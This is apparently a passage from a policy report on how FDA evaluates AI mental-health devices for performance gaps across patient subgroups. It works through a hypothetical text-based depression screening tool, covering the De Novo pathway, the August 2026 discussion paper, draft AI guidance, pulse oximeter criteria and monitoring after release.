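| Usability assessment | Show that nurses understand that an unflagged patient may still be depressed |
| Labeling that gives the accuracy figures, explains the cutoffs and warns against stand-alone diagnosis | Disclose the test results, justify the threshold and state that a clinician must make the diagnosis |

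These controls, written specifically for autism aids, require a company to report overall sensitivity but not results by race, sex or language. FDA could still ask for those results during review.

The study behind Canvas Dx did examine subgroups. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder* (Megerian et al., 2022) compared the device's results with specialists' diagnoses of 425 children aged 18 to 72 months. Specialists diagnosed autism in 122 of them. The device gives no result when its information is insufficient, which happened for 290 children (68%). Among the other 135, it correctly identified 63 of 64 children with autism (98% sensitivity) and 56 of 71 without it (79% specificity).

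Megerian and colleagues found no significant differences in performance by sex, race or ethnicity, household income or parental education. This is encouraging but weak evidence of equal performance, because only 64 children with autism received a result. Some racial and ethnic groups must have included very few of these children, and a study of that size could easily miss a substantial difference.

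The high number of children without a result also matters for bias assessment. Sensitivity was 98% among children with autism who received a result, but the device correctly identified only 63 of all 122 children with autism, or 52%. Giving no result is safer than giving an unreliable one, and a clinician can refer those children to a specialist. But a device that more often gives no result for one group helps that group less, even if its results are equally accurate across groups.

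The example tool could have this problem if it could return "not enough text". Suppose it did so for 12 of the 20 depressed patients whose first language is not English, and flagged 7 of the other 8. Its sensitivity among patients with a result would be 88%, slightly above the 85% for native speakers, but it would have flagged only 35% of all the depressed patients in the group. A developer should therefore report, for each group, how often the tool gives no result and how accurate it is when it gives one.

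### The likely pathway for the example tool

De Novo seems the most likely pathway for the example tool. Gupta explains that FDA has authorized few diagnostic devices for mental health, so a novel one may have a new intended use and need De Novo classification. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Kintsugi, a commercial product with a similar purpose, was preparing a De Novo submission in November 2025. Kintsugi analyzed voices for signs of depression and anxiety.

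The developer might prefer a 510(k), but the possible predicates are poor matches. Autism aids serve children with a different condition. FDA has authorized software that treats depression, but treatment is a different intended use from finding new cases. Computerized attention tests, which clinicians use when assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), reached the market through 510(k)s. However, they only report measures such as impulsivity, while a tool that flags "possible depression" indicates that the patient may have a particular condition.

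FDA would be more likely to require premarket approval if it decided that special controls could not adequately reduce the risk. An autonomous version that diagnosed depression and started treatment might raise that concern, while a flag that a clinician reviews probably would not. These are inferences, because FDA has not published a decision on a text-based tool of this kind.

Some consumer advocates want more demanding review for all AI mental health devices. At FDA's November 2025 advisory committee meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that 510(k) review is inappropriate for these devices, and that De Novo and premarket approval should require randomized controlled trials. Software executives at the same meeting complained that the process is already slow and expensive for small companies.

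Zuckerman's proposal fits treatment devices better than screening tools. A diagnostic accuracy study can show whether the example tool finds depression equally well across groups. A randomized trial could show whether using the tool improves patients' health, which also matters, but it might not measure how many cases the tool missed. If FDA required only a trial, the developer could show an average benefit without discovering the gap between native speakers and other patients.

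In a De Novo request, the developer can propose its own special controls. Gupta lists likely ones for diagnostic mental health devices, including clinical performance testing before authorization and a plan for managing performance afterward. The example tool's developer could propose that sensitivity be reported by first language, with a minimum number of depressed patients in each language group. This requirement would also bind competitors that later used the tool as a predicate, so a company that had paid for a thorough study would have a commercial reason to propose it.

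### What FDA and its advisers said in November 2025

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The committee consists of outside experts, and neither its advice nor FDA's briefing material is binding.

FDA defined mental health diagnostics to include any device that contributes to assessing, evaluating, monitoring or diagnosing a patient. The example tool would fit this definition. FDA also said that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorized was for mental health.

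That statement is hard to reconcile with the autism aids. In its briefing, FDA counts autism as a mental illness for the purposes of the meeting and lists autism aids among mental health diagnostics. Megerian and colleagues describe one of these aids, Canvas Dx, as based on artificial intelligence. Michelle Tarver, the director of FDA's device center, made a narrower claim at the meeting, that none of the authorized devices involved generative AI for mental health conditions. The health department's statement to MedTech Dive indicates that this was still true in September 2026.

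Some generative AI products for mental health can still reach patients without FDA authorization. Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone, is taking part in TEMPO, an FDA pilot. MedTech Dive reports that participants can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization. A product's participation in such a program is therefore not evidence that FDA has found it safe and effective.

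Gupta advised developers of diagnostic devices to design their studies around the intended use and to define an appropriate way of determining "clinical truth" (the reference standard). FDA also wants to know how a device would fit into existing methods of assessment. A depression tool that performs well alone may add little in a clinic that already gives every patient a questionnaire. Or it might add something for only one group, for example if patients with limited English often leave the questionnaire blank but send messages.

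Gupta lists "lack of generalizability" among the risks, meaning a device may work less well for patients or in settings unlike those in its study. Gupta does not name particular groups in the presentation or say how many patients a study needs from each.

The committee was more specific about populations. FDA had asked it to consider a hypothetical language-model device that gives therapy to adults already diagnosed with major depression. Members warned of bias "magnified at scale" and of inequities related to digital access, language and literacy. They wanted studies to exclude as few people as possible and to report how often a device missed safety events. FDA also recorded their view that study participants should reflect patients in real-world settings.

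This advice concerned a treatment device, but the point about exclusions applies at least as strongly to screening. A company might leave out patients who have limited English, misuse alcohol or have another psychiatric condition, because their records are harder to interpret. The accuracy figures would be cleaner, but they would provide little information about how well the tool works for many of the patients who message a primary care clinic.

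FDA then asked about a version sold without a prescription that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. The committee considered this much riskier. Diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and members thought AI systems at the time could not do this reliably. They wanted extensive randomized trials and evidence that the device agreed closely with clinicians. For a device covering several conditions, they also worried that underserved patients might be left with software while others saw a clinician.

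A comparison of accuracy would not reveal that last concern. A tool could be equally sensitive for every group, yet one clinic might respond to its flags with a doctor's appointment and another with a link to a chatbot. Developers can specify in the labeling what should follow a flag, but clinics decide what patients receive.

FDA's hypothetical device was for adults aged 22 and older, and the agency treated anyone younger as a child or adolescent. The committee wanted much stronger evidence for this younger group, including large, well-controlled pediatric trials. FDA might ask the example tool's developer for separate evidence on patients aged 18 to 21, even though the developer may think of them as adults. FDA does not always draw the line at 22, since it cleared UpDoc for patients aged 18 and older. The developer should ask the agency about the age cutoff before recruiting.

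### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices sets no expectations for developers. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the accompanying web page, states that the paper does not even propose expectations for evidence in future submissions. FDA also left open whether the paper's ideas would require new legal authority.

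The example tool may or may not fall within the paper's scope. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes FDA's definition of generative AI as models that imitate input data to produce synthetic content, such as text or images. A version of the tool that used a language model only to calculate a number might not meet this definition, but one that also wrote a summary of the patient's symptoms for the nurse probably would. The testing ideas are useful for either version because both must interpret varied human language.

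#### Two measures of risk

FDA suggests assessing each function of a device on two axes. The first, activity, covers how strongly the function directs action and how independently it acts. The second covers how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on the activity axis, with FDA's examples for several of them.

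| Position on the activity axis | FDA's example | Possible version of the depression tool |
|---|---|---|
| Information that does not direct action | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event | A score in the patient's record |
| Information that directs action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | "Contact this patient today" |
| Action supervised by a clinician | Assigning a diagnosis, if a clinician supervises | A depression diagnosis added to the record under a clinician's supervision |
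| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician | Diagnosing depression and starting treatment with no clinician involved |

The original example tool, which adds a flag suggesting follow-up, falls somewhere between the first two positions. FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by the substance of the message. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive output would not make it less directive.

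The tool's place on the consequences axis depends on what it might miss. A delay in recognizing mild depression may do limited harm if the patient has another appointment soon, but a missed warning of suicide could be fatal. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says the same output may carry a different risk when it goes to a generalist instead of a specialist. That could raise the assessed risk of a tool for primary care nurses, who may be less able than a psychiatrist to spot an error. FDA also regards excessive escalation as a harm, so lowering the threshold until the tool flags nearly everyone would reduce missed cases but create another harm.

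These axes do not capture differences between groups. The example tool would have the same position for native English speakers and for other patients, because its function and the potential harm are the same, even though it misses 15% of depressed patients in one group and 50% in the other. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in an established risk-management standard, with greater independence making harm more probable. On that reading, a developer would still need to estimate the probability separately for each group.

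Covington points out that FDA does not link positions on the axes to its three device classes or to particular amounts of evidence. A developer can use the axes to organize a risk analysis, but not to determine whether to file a 510(k) or how many patients to study.

#### Benchmarking and subgroup performance

FDA's proposed evaluation resembles the way physicians qualify to practice. A device would first undergo benchmarking, a set of standardized tests outside patient care, like physicians' examinations. It would then undergo clinical confirmation, which measures its performance with real patients or in realistic conditions. The company would test the finished device, including the instructions given to the model and the safeguards, because testing the underlying language model alone would not show how the product behaves.

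Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, which cover safety, clinical proficiency, generalizability and, for devices that carry out several steps on their own, the ability to do so safely. One of the two generalizability elements is "subgroup performance", which covers demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels. This element is especially relevant to text-based screening because two people of the same race, sex and age may describe low mood in very different words. Many discussions of bias in medical AI cover only those three traits.

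For demographic testing, the developer of the example tool could use the interview results already described. To test the effect of dialect, it could ask speakers of several dialects to express the same symptoms in their own words and then compare the scores. To test the effect of literacy, it could compare scores for long, carefully written messages with scores for short ones with misspellings. Accents would matter only if patients or clinicians dictated their text, because transcription errors could remove or alter evidence of depression.

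These tests can show that the tool responds to the form of a message when only its content should matter, but not how many depressed patients it misses in practice. People who speak different dialects may also mention different symptoms, or may not write to their clinic about mood at all.

Published benchmarks have weaknesses too. FDA mentions lack of representativeness and data contamination, which occurs when the test material was in a model's training data. Developers might try to fill gaps with synthetic messages, and Wilson Sonsini reports that FDA asked how companies should account for differences between synthetic and real data. These differences are especially important for dialect, because a language model writing the test messages may produce a stereotyped version that the tool interprets more easily than the real dialect.

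FDA names the subgroups but gives no minimum sample size, list of dialects or acceptable difference in performance. A developer could claim to have addressed the element after testing two dialects or twelve. Until FDA issues guidance, the element is mainly useful as a checklist of groups a reviewer might ask about.

A company that builds on another firm's language model may not know which groups the model's training data represented. FDA proposed a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially give the agency such information, including benchmark results by subgroup. Device companies could refer to the file with permission. FDA acknowledged that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and even a complete file would not replace testing of the finished device.

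#### Clinical confirmation

FDA describes five approaches to clinical confirmation and suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. This report applies them to the example tool below as an illustration.

| Approach | How it might work for the example tool | Main limitation for subgroup results |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the tool on past records | Old diagnoses may omit cases that clinicians overlooked |
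| Shadow deployment | Run it in a clinic while hiding its flags from staff | Someone must also assess unflagged patients |
| Standardized patient interactions | Have trained actors write or speak as patients | Actors may not reproduce how real groups communicate |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge real cases | Reviewers may share the original clinicians' blind spots |
| Prospective study | Enroll patients and interview them as they use the tool | Small groups require deliberate recruitment |

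Shadow deployment with diagnostic interviews seems particularly suitable. The tool would receive ordinary messages from the clinic's own patients, but its errors would not affect their care. Interviewers would have to see some patients the tool had not flagged, because otherwise the developer could not calculate sensitivity.

The choice of comparator could also conceal bias. For outputs without a single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". If the typical clinician overlooks depression in older men, a tool that does equally badly would pass the comparison with the median clinician, but independent interviews would reveal the missed cases. FDA also asks whether developers should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would receive without it. A tool that finds half the cases in an underserved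 group may still be an improvement if clinicians currently find a quarter, although that would not justify hiding that the tool performs better in other groups.

### Disagreement over evidence before and after sale

Much of the debate concerns FDA's suggestion that it might accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for stronger monitoring afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports this, arguing that a premarket study examines one version of a device in one population, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt companies before they make a sale. Innolitics has a financial interest in the outcome because it offers to build testing systems and prepare FDA submissions for developers.

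Lenz, a device regulation specialist, is more skeptical. She writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the established checks that a product meets its specifications and its users' needs. She also objects that FDA discusses how to test devices without explaining how developers should set the requirements a device must pass. This is the central omission for subgroup performance, because a company needs to decide what difference between subgroups would be unacceptable before it sees the results. Lenz doubts that FDA will readily accept monitoring in place of premarket evidence, since in her experience it has been reluctant to even where its guidance allows it.

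Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed such a trade before FDA published the paper. At the November 2025 meeting, its representative, Michael Abrams, argued that FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He wanted developers to address changes in a model's performance during premarket review. At the same meeting, Nicholas Jacobson, a psychologist who helped create a generative AI therapy program, argued instead that developers should test models continually while FDA audits the process, because models change so quickly.

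Physicians' representatives have asked for safeguards at both stages. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. She called for diverse training data, controlled research, human oversight and strong monitoring after sale. Jacobson had earlier described a randomized trial in which his program improved symptoms of depression and anxiety. That trial tested treatment, so it isn't evidence that a language model can screen equally well across groups.

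For hospitals, the dispute is partly about who would do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed FDA's attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. She said that academic medical centers already examine AI tools closely, but that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working and do not always do so. A small clinic without data scientists would depend even more on the vendor.

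Monitoring is a poor substitute for premarket evidence about small groups unless someone designs it to find missed cases. In the example population, only 2% of patients are both depressed and native speakers of a language other than English. A yearly review of 200 randomly chosen patients would include about four such people on average, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 50% from one of 85%. Reviewing only flagged patients would be worse, since it would exclude everyone the tool had missed. A useful plan would sample more patients from the smaller group, including unflagged ones, and give them the same diagnostic interview as in the original study.

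## The subgroup evidence FDA expects before and after release

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software covers subgroup evidence from data collection through monitoring after release. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finalizing that draft as a second-tier goal, to be met if resources permitted. FDA moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, and Taylor reports that the agency was taking comments on its new priorities until November 30, 2026. No final version of the guidance had appeared by early December.

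The final text may differ from the draft. McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two major trade associations considered the draft at least partly redundant with existing guidance. In the meantime, developers can ask FDA for feedback on a study plan through its Q-Submission program before recruiting participants.

The draft defines AI bias as a potential tendency to produce incorrect results systematically because of limitations in the training data or mistaken assumptions in the machine learning process. This definition depends on the cause of the errors, which a developer who finds a sensitivity of 85% in one group and 50% in another may not know. FDA recommends reporting subgroup results whether or not the cause is known.

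### Collecting representative data

FDA recommends that developers state where and when they collected their data, how large each dataset is, and what they did to make enrollment more diverse. They should also explain how the data represent the device's intended patients. The characteristics FDA lists include disease severity and subtype, other illnesses, sex, age, race, ethnicity, height, weight, equipment and collection site. For the example tool, representative data would include people with mild and severe depression, as well as people without depression who write about poor sleep because of grief or a thyroid disorder.

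FDA generally considers a single collection site inadequate. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate for clinical validation, and that a mix of settings, such as academic and community hospitals, may help. Sites far apart can still have similar patients. For example, three suburban clinics in different states could all have very few patients who learned English as adults.

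Foreign data need a separate justification that covers differences in demographics, medical practice and how common the disease is. FDA says AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices because they can be more sensitive to quirks in the data. Text is a clear example, since British and American patients may describe the same low mood in different words.

FDA also warns about confounding, where a model learns something that merely accompanies the disease. Its example is a set of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas. Clinical notes can have the same problem. Doctors at one clinic might use a special note template whenever they suspect depression. The example tool could learn to recognize the template, and would then miss patients whose doctors hadn't suspected depression. The tool would still look accurate if the test data came from the same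 clinic.

Developers may clean their training data by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records, but FDA recommends processing test data only in ways that match real use. Dropping very short or badly misspelled messages from the test set would make the tool look better than it is, probably most of all for patients with limited English.

Some records lack the patient characteristics a developer needs. For example, a clinic may record who needs an interpreter but not each patient's first language. FDA accepts that such gaps occur, but asks developers to explain why the information is missing, why the data are still usable, and how they have controlled the risk of having no demographic analysis.

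### Establishing who has the condition

FDA recommends that developers explain how they established their reference standard, how uncertain it is, and what they did with unclear or missing results. If the standard relies on clinicians' judgments, FDA also recommends reporting how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they saw, how they settled disagreements, and how much their judgments varied.

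These questions are harder to answer for depression than for many physical conditions, because no blood test or scan can settle a disputed case. FDA notes that devices resembling survey instruments, which measure less well-defined characteristics, may need extra evidence of construct validity, meaning that the device measures what its maker says it measures. The maker of the example tool might need to show that its score reflects depression rather than general unhappiness or a habit of writing long messages.

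A flawed reference standard can hide a gap between groups. In the example, 20 patients whose first language is not English have depression, and the tool flags 10 of them. If the interviewers work only in English and overlook 8 of the 20, all of whom the tool also missed, the developer would count 12 depressed patients and 10 correct flags. The apparent sensitivity would be 83%, close to the 85% for native speakers, but the true sensitivity would still be 50%.

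FDA recommends reporting variation between clinicians, but doing so would help catch this error only if the developer reported the variation by group. Even then, good agreement would not rule out the error, because two interviewers can make the same mistake. Interviewing patients in their preferred language is a more direct remedy.

### Keeping the test data separate

FDA recommends that developers keep test data away from the people building the model, and that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. Otherwise information can leak from one dataset into the other and inflate the results. Leakage is easy to overlook in medical text because clinicians often copy passages from one note into the next. If a patient's March note is in the training data and the April note is in the test data, the tool may be tested partly on text it was trained on.

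The study should also be masked, so that interviewers do not see the tool's flags, people using the tool do not see the interview results, and developers do not see the test data. FDA wants the study protocol and statistical plan fixed in advance and warns against adjusting the model after seeing the test results. A developer who discovers the 50% figure and retrains the tool therefore needs new test patients to show that the retraining worked.

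### Which groups to analyze, and what to do when they are small

In its advice on statistical plans, FDA names the subgroups that an analysis should generally include. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the example tool.

| Subgroup | Possible analysis for the example tool |
|---|---|
| Sex, age, race and ethnicity | Sensitivity and specificity for each group |
| Disease variables | Mild compared with severe depression |
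| Clinical site | Each clinic in the study |
| Data acquisition equipment | Typed messages compared with dictated notes |
| Conditions for use, including user skill | Nurses compared with physicians acting on flags |
| Device configuration | Each threshold a clinic can choose |
| Other relevant confounding factors | First language, dialect, literacy and message length |

FDA's list doesn't include language, probably because the agency wrote it with images and physiological signals in mind. A developer could report every characteristic FDA names and still miss the gap in the example. Language is still relevant under the last row, where FDA asks about any factor that may affect performance. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper also mentions dialect and literacy directly.

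FDA's expectations for a small subgroup depend on what the developer wants to claim. If the developer advertises that the tool works well for adults over 75, the study needs enough of them to support that claim statistically. If the developer makes no claim about a specific subgroup, FDA does not expect the study to have enough patients for a conclusive test in every subgroup. The developer should still try to include "reasonable numbers" so that the results have "meaning and context". FDA does not say how many patients are reasonable.

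This is a workable compromise, because testing every combination of race, age, sex and language conclusively would make most studies unaffordable. But it gives developers a reason to make no claims about the groups they know least about. The company selling the example tool could study 20 depressed patients whose first language is not English and report the result without settling how well the tool works for such patients.

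FDA wants all performance estimates reported with confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the estimates are. With 10 of 20 cases found, a 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 30% to 70%. For native speakers, with 68 of 80 found, it runs from about 76% to 91%. The intervals do not overlap, so chance probably does not explain the whole gap, though its true size is very uncertain.

Developers can make these intervals misleadingly narrow by counting messages instead of people. If each of the 20 patients sent 30 messages, the study would have 600 messages but only 20 depressed people in that group. FDA recommends statistical methods that account for repeated observations from the same patient.

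For tools that give no result when the input is poor, FDA recommends counting the cases the quality filter discards, then recalculating performance as if the model had failed on all of them. A developer can repeat this calculation for each subgroup.

Finally, FDA may want evidence of how well the tool and its user perform together. For the example tool, this evidence would show whether nurses who see its flags identify more depressed patients than nurses who do not. The result could differ by group even if the software were equally accurate for every group, for example if nurses followed up flags less often when they needed to book an interpreter.

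### FDA's worked example

FDA ends the draft with a fictional public summary for software that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". The study includes 25,000 patients from five health systems, 20% of whom have the disease. The software finds 84% of the cases (95% confidence interval, 82.9% to 85%). Sensitivity by race ranges from 81.6% among American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 85.3% among white patients. Among age groups, sensitivity is lowest in patients over 79, at 82.1%.

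The example has a useful layout but is a weak model for bias assessment. FDA requires the lower end of the fictional study's confidence interval to reach 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value across all patients, but sets no target for any subgroup. The text-based tool could pass this kind of test while missing half the cases in one group. Its overall sensitivity is 78%, with an interval of about 69% to 85%, so it would meet a target of 65% for the lower end.

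Even a large study can reveal little about its smallest groups. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the 25,000 patients in FDA's example, or 75 people. If 20% of them have Disease X, the sensitivity estimate rests on about 15 patients. If the tool detected 13 of those 15, the confidence interval would run from roughly 62% to 96%. FDA tells developers to report intervals for every subgroup, but its example uses placeholders, so readers can't see how wide the intervals would be.

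In its fictional study, FDA reports results by race, age, equipment and hospital, but not by sex or ethnicity, although it names both as subgroups to analyze. The study also excludes anyone whose age or race is missing from the record. In a real study, that rule could remove patients who distrust the health system and decline to answer. FDA labels the training hospitals A and B and the test sites A through E, so a reader can't tell whether the same two hospitals supplied both training and test data. Elsewhere in the draft, FDA asks developers to identify sites uniquely and consistently.

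### Labeling and the model card

Federal regulations require device labeling to include adequate directions for use. FDA recommends that makers of AI devices meet this requirement partly by describing the demographic makeup of the model's development data, the reference standard, overall accuracy, performance in important subgroups and all known limitations. If a clinic can choose among several thresholds, the labeling should give subgroup results for each one.

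Health systems and device makers may also define subgroups differently. FDA points out that one health system may record sex at birth under "sex" while a device maker means self-reported sex. A text tool has the same problem with language. A patient whose clinic records list English as the preferred language may not have grown up speaking it, so the clinic could wrongly assume that the 85% figure applies.

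FDA suggests, but does not require, a model card, a short standardized description of what a model does, how well it works and where it may fail. The suggested contents include known biases and patient groups poorly represented in the developer's data. FDA's completed card for Disease X includes a warning that only 10% of the study's patients were under 40, but it lists accuracy only for all patients combined. The subgroup tables are elsewhere in the summary that contains the card. A card for the example tool would be more useful if it listed both sensitivity figures next to the overall 78%.

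FDA warns, however, that telling users about a significant risk, including poor performance in a subpopulation, may not control that risk adequately. It is less strict about non-device decision support, where disclosure alone can be enough to keep a product outside device regulation. FDA also writes that poor subgroup performance may affect which patients a device is for, so it might authorize the example tool only for native English speakers. That restriction would protect other patients from false reassurance but leave them without the tool.

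### Guidance on demographic data and the 2022 diversity law

For details about demographic data, FDA refers developers to older guidance, including *Evaluation and Reporting of Age-, Race-, and Ethnicity-Specific Data in Medical Device Clinical Studies*, finalized in September 2017. This nonbinding guidance recommends planning for relevant group differences when designing a study, enrolling patients who reflect the intended population, and reporting who took part and how results varied. It covers clinical studies of devices in general, so it applies to the example tool's interview study but doesn't specifically address software that reads text.

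The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 requires sponsors of certain device studies to give FDA a diversity action plan. The plan sets enrollment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, explains them, and describes how the sponsor will meet them. It does not require the device to be equally accurate across groups, so a developer could meet every enrollment goal with a tool that works badly for one group.

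The requirement's status has been uncertain since January 2025. FDA had published draft guidance on the plans in June 2024, then removed it from its website after President Trump issued executive orders against federal diversity programs. The agency restored the page in February 2025 under a court order. Neither step changed the statute, which only Congress can repeal. But the duty applies only to studies that begin enrolling more than 180 days after FDA issues final guidance, and FDA missed the June 2025 deadline for issuing it. The guidance is also not on the device center's list for fiscal 2026.

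FDA can therefore delay the legal requirement by not finalizing its guidance. Before recruiting, a developer should check whether the final guidance has been issued and whether the law covers its type of study. Diverse enrollment is worthwhile either way, because reviewers can still ask how the data represent the intended patients.

### Why pulse oximeters have a number

On the same day as the AI draft, FDA issued another draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Laboratory studies suggest that some are less accurate in people with dark skin, especially at low oxygen levels, where an error may delay treatment. FDA proposes numerical criteria for how much the performance of pulse oximeters may differ by skin tone, but it proposes none for AI devices in general.

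Part of the explanation is that oximetry has a physical reference standard. A laboratory can measure oxygen directly in a sample of arterial blood and compare it with the device's reading. The usual summary of accuracy is the root mean square difference, known as Arms:

Arms = √[sum of (device reading − blood measurement)² ÷ number of paired readings]

This figure can hide a group difference, much as overall sensitivity can. Suppose 80% of readings come from people with lighter skin and are off by 2 percentage points, while the other 20% come from people with darker skin and are off by 5. The overall Arms is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 25), or about 2.9 points, well below the 5-point error for people with darker skin. A separate limit on the difference between groups addresses this problem. One limit can apply to all oximeters because they report the same quantity in the same units.

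FDA also had years of evidence and expert advice to draw on. It warned the public about oximeter accuracy in February 2021, helped arrange studies in adults and children, and consulted advisory panels in 2022 and 2024. The 2022 panel concluded that the performance differences increased the risk to patients with dark skin, and recommended a standard way to assess skin pigmentation. It also noted that other factors, such as poor blood flow, explain part of the difference.

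None of these conditions holds for text-based screening. Depression has no equivalent of the blood sample, and developers can choose different interviews as their reference standard. Language background has no single scale. Text tools also differ in the text they analyze and the actions they recommend, so the same gap can have different consequences. A gap of ten percentage points in sensitivity might be tolerable if every patient also completes a questionnaire, but not if the tool's output alone determines whom a nurse calls. A numerical limit would be more practical for one narrow type of product, and FDA could write one as a special control after reviewing the first such tool.

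The oximeter draft could affect the market before any text-based equivalent exists. Healthcare Dive reported that FDA wants makers of older oximeters to test them for "non-disparate performance" and submit the results, and plans to publish an online list of devices with that label. A public list would let hospitals favor devices that perform similarly across skin tones. But the proposed criteria are not in force. FDA listed the oximeter guidance as "under construction" for fiscal 2026, and Taylor reports that finalizing it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027.

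### Monitoring after release

After release, device makers are already legally required to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA, and to run a quality system that manages risk. These rules are poorly suited to finding unequal performance. If the example tool fails to flag a depressed patient, the clinic may never learn that she was depressed, so nobody will report a malfunction.

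FDA recommends that makers of AI devices actively monitor performance. A monitoring plan might track changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, the form of the input data and user behavior. It should also explain how the company will correct problems and tell users about them. FDA does not generally require such a plan in a 510(k) unless a special control calls for one. It may create that special control through De Novo, or make monitoring a condition of premarket approval.

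Demographic changes can reduce a tool's accuracy even if the software stays the same. In the original example, patients whose first language is not English account for 20% of depression cases, and overall sensitivity is 78%. If a clinic opens a branch in an immigrant neighborhood and their share of cases rises to 50%, overall sensitivity falls to 67.5%, even though sensitivity within each group is unchanged. A company that monitored only the overall figure might look for a software fault. Monitoring each group would show that the drop came from the change in patient mix.

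In the Disease X example, software recalculates performance every six months and emails the clinic and the manufacturer if the result is outside the expected range. A new site collects data for a month before using the model on all its patients. Automatic recalculation is plausible for a heart condition because many patients later have an echocardiogram, a scan that shows whether they have the condition. A depression tool has no such routine check. Without interviews of unflagged patients, its developer would have only indirect signs of a change in performance, such as a falling flag rate in one language group.

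### Changing the tool without a new submission

If monitoring reveals a gap, the developer will want to retrain the tool. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission unless an authorized predetermined change control plan covers it. FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). The current version, which has the same title, dates from August 18, 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

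FDA recommends that a plan contain a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. FDA reviews the plan as part of a 510(k), De Novo request or premarket approval application. The guidance is not binding, but a company may legally skip a new submission only for changes that follow an authorized plan.

Changes should also stay within the device's intended use. The following classifications for the example tool are illustrations, and FDA could decide differently after seeing the details.

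| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? | Subgroup check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more messages from patients whose first language is not English | Probably | Test both language groups on new patients |
| Accept messages from a different record system | Probably | Check that missing or shortened text does not affect one group more |
| Read messages in Spanish | Perhaps, if the plan specifies the language and a full validation study | Compare Spanish and English results using interviews in each language |
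| Screen adolescents | Unlikely, because the intended patients change | New study and probably a new submission |
| Flag anxiety as well as depression | Unlikely, because the intended use changes | New study and probably a new submission |

The acceptance criteria determine whether the plan protects subgroup performance. Suppose an update raises the number of depressed native speakers the tool finds from 68 to 75 of 80, but lowers the number of depressed non-native speakers it finds from 10 to 7 of 20. Overall sensitivity rises from 78% to 82%, while sensitivity among non-native speakers falls from 50% to 35%. If the plan requires only that overall sensitivity not fall, the company may release the update.

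A better plan would set a minimum performance level for each important group and forbid any meaningful decline from the previous version. It would also specify how many new patients the company must test, because a change of three patients out of 20 could easily be chance. If the company reused the same 20 patients for every update, it would gradually learn which changes suit those patients, and their results would stop being an independent test.

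If an update fails the agreed criteria, the developer cannot release it under the plan. The developer can try again using the authorized methods, but will probably need a new submission to lower the criteria, use different methods, or make a significant change that the plan didn't describe, because FDA hasn't reviewed these departures. A developer who expects to find gaps between groups after release therefore has good reason to include retraining for those groups in the original plan.

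### What public summaries actually report

FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorizes, and reviews of these summaries have found little demographic information. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices authorized between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% did not report their age. These figures cover only participant demographics. A summary can include the fact that 14% of participants were Black, for example, without reporting how well the device worked for them.

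*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices and found clinical performance studies in the summaries of 505. Of those 505, 29% provided sex-specific data and 23% addressed age subgroups, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

The two reviews cover devices that FDA authorized before January 2025, so they provide a baseline but cannot test compliance with the AI draft. FDA had recommended analysis by age, race and ethnicity since 2017, but most public summaries still contained none. That nonbinding recommendation evidently had a limited effect on what companies published, so finalizing the AI draft may not change reporting much unless FDA reviewers insist.

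A public summary covers only part of what a company submits to FDA. Companies can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and FDA reviewers may have seen unpublished subgroup tables. Instead of a summary, a company seeking a 510(k) may file a statement promising to supply safety and effectiveness information on request. Reviews of public summaries therefore cannot show how often FDA authorized a device without subgroup evidence.

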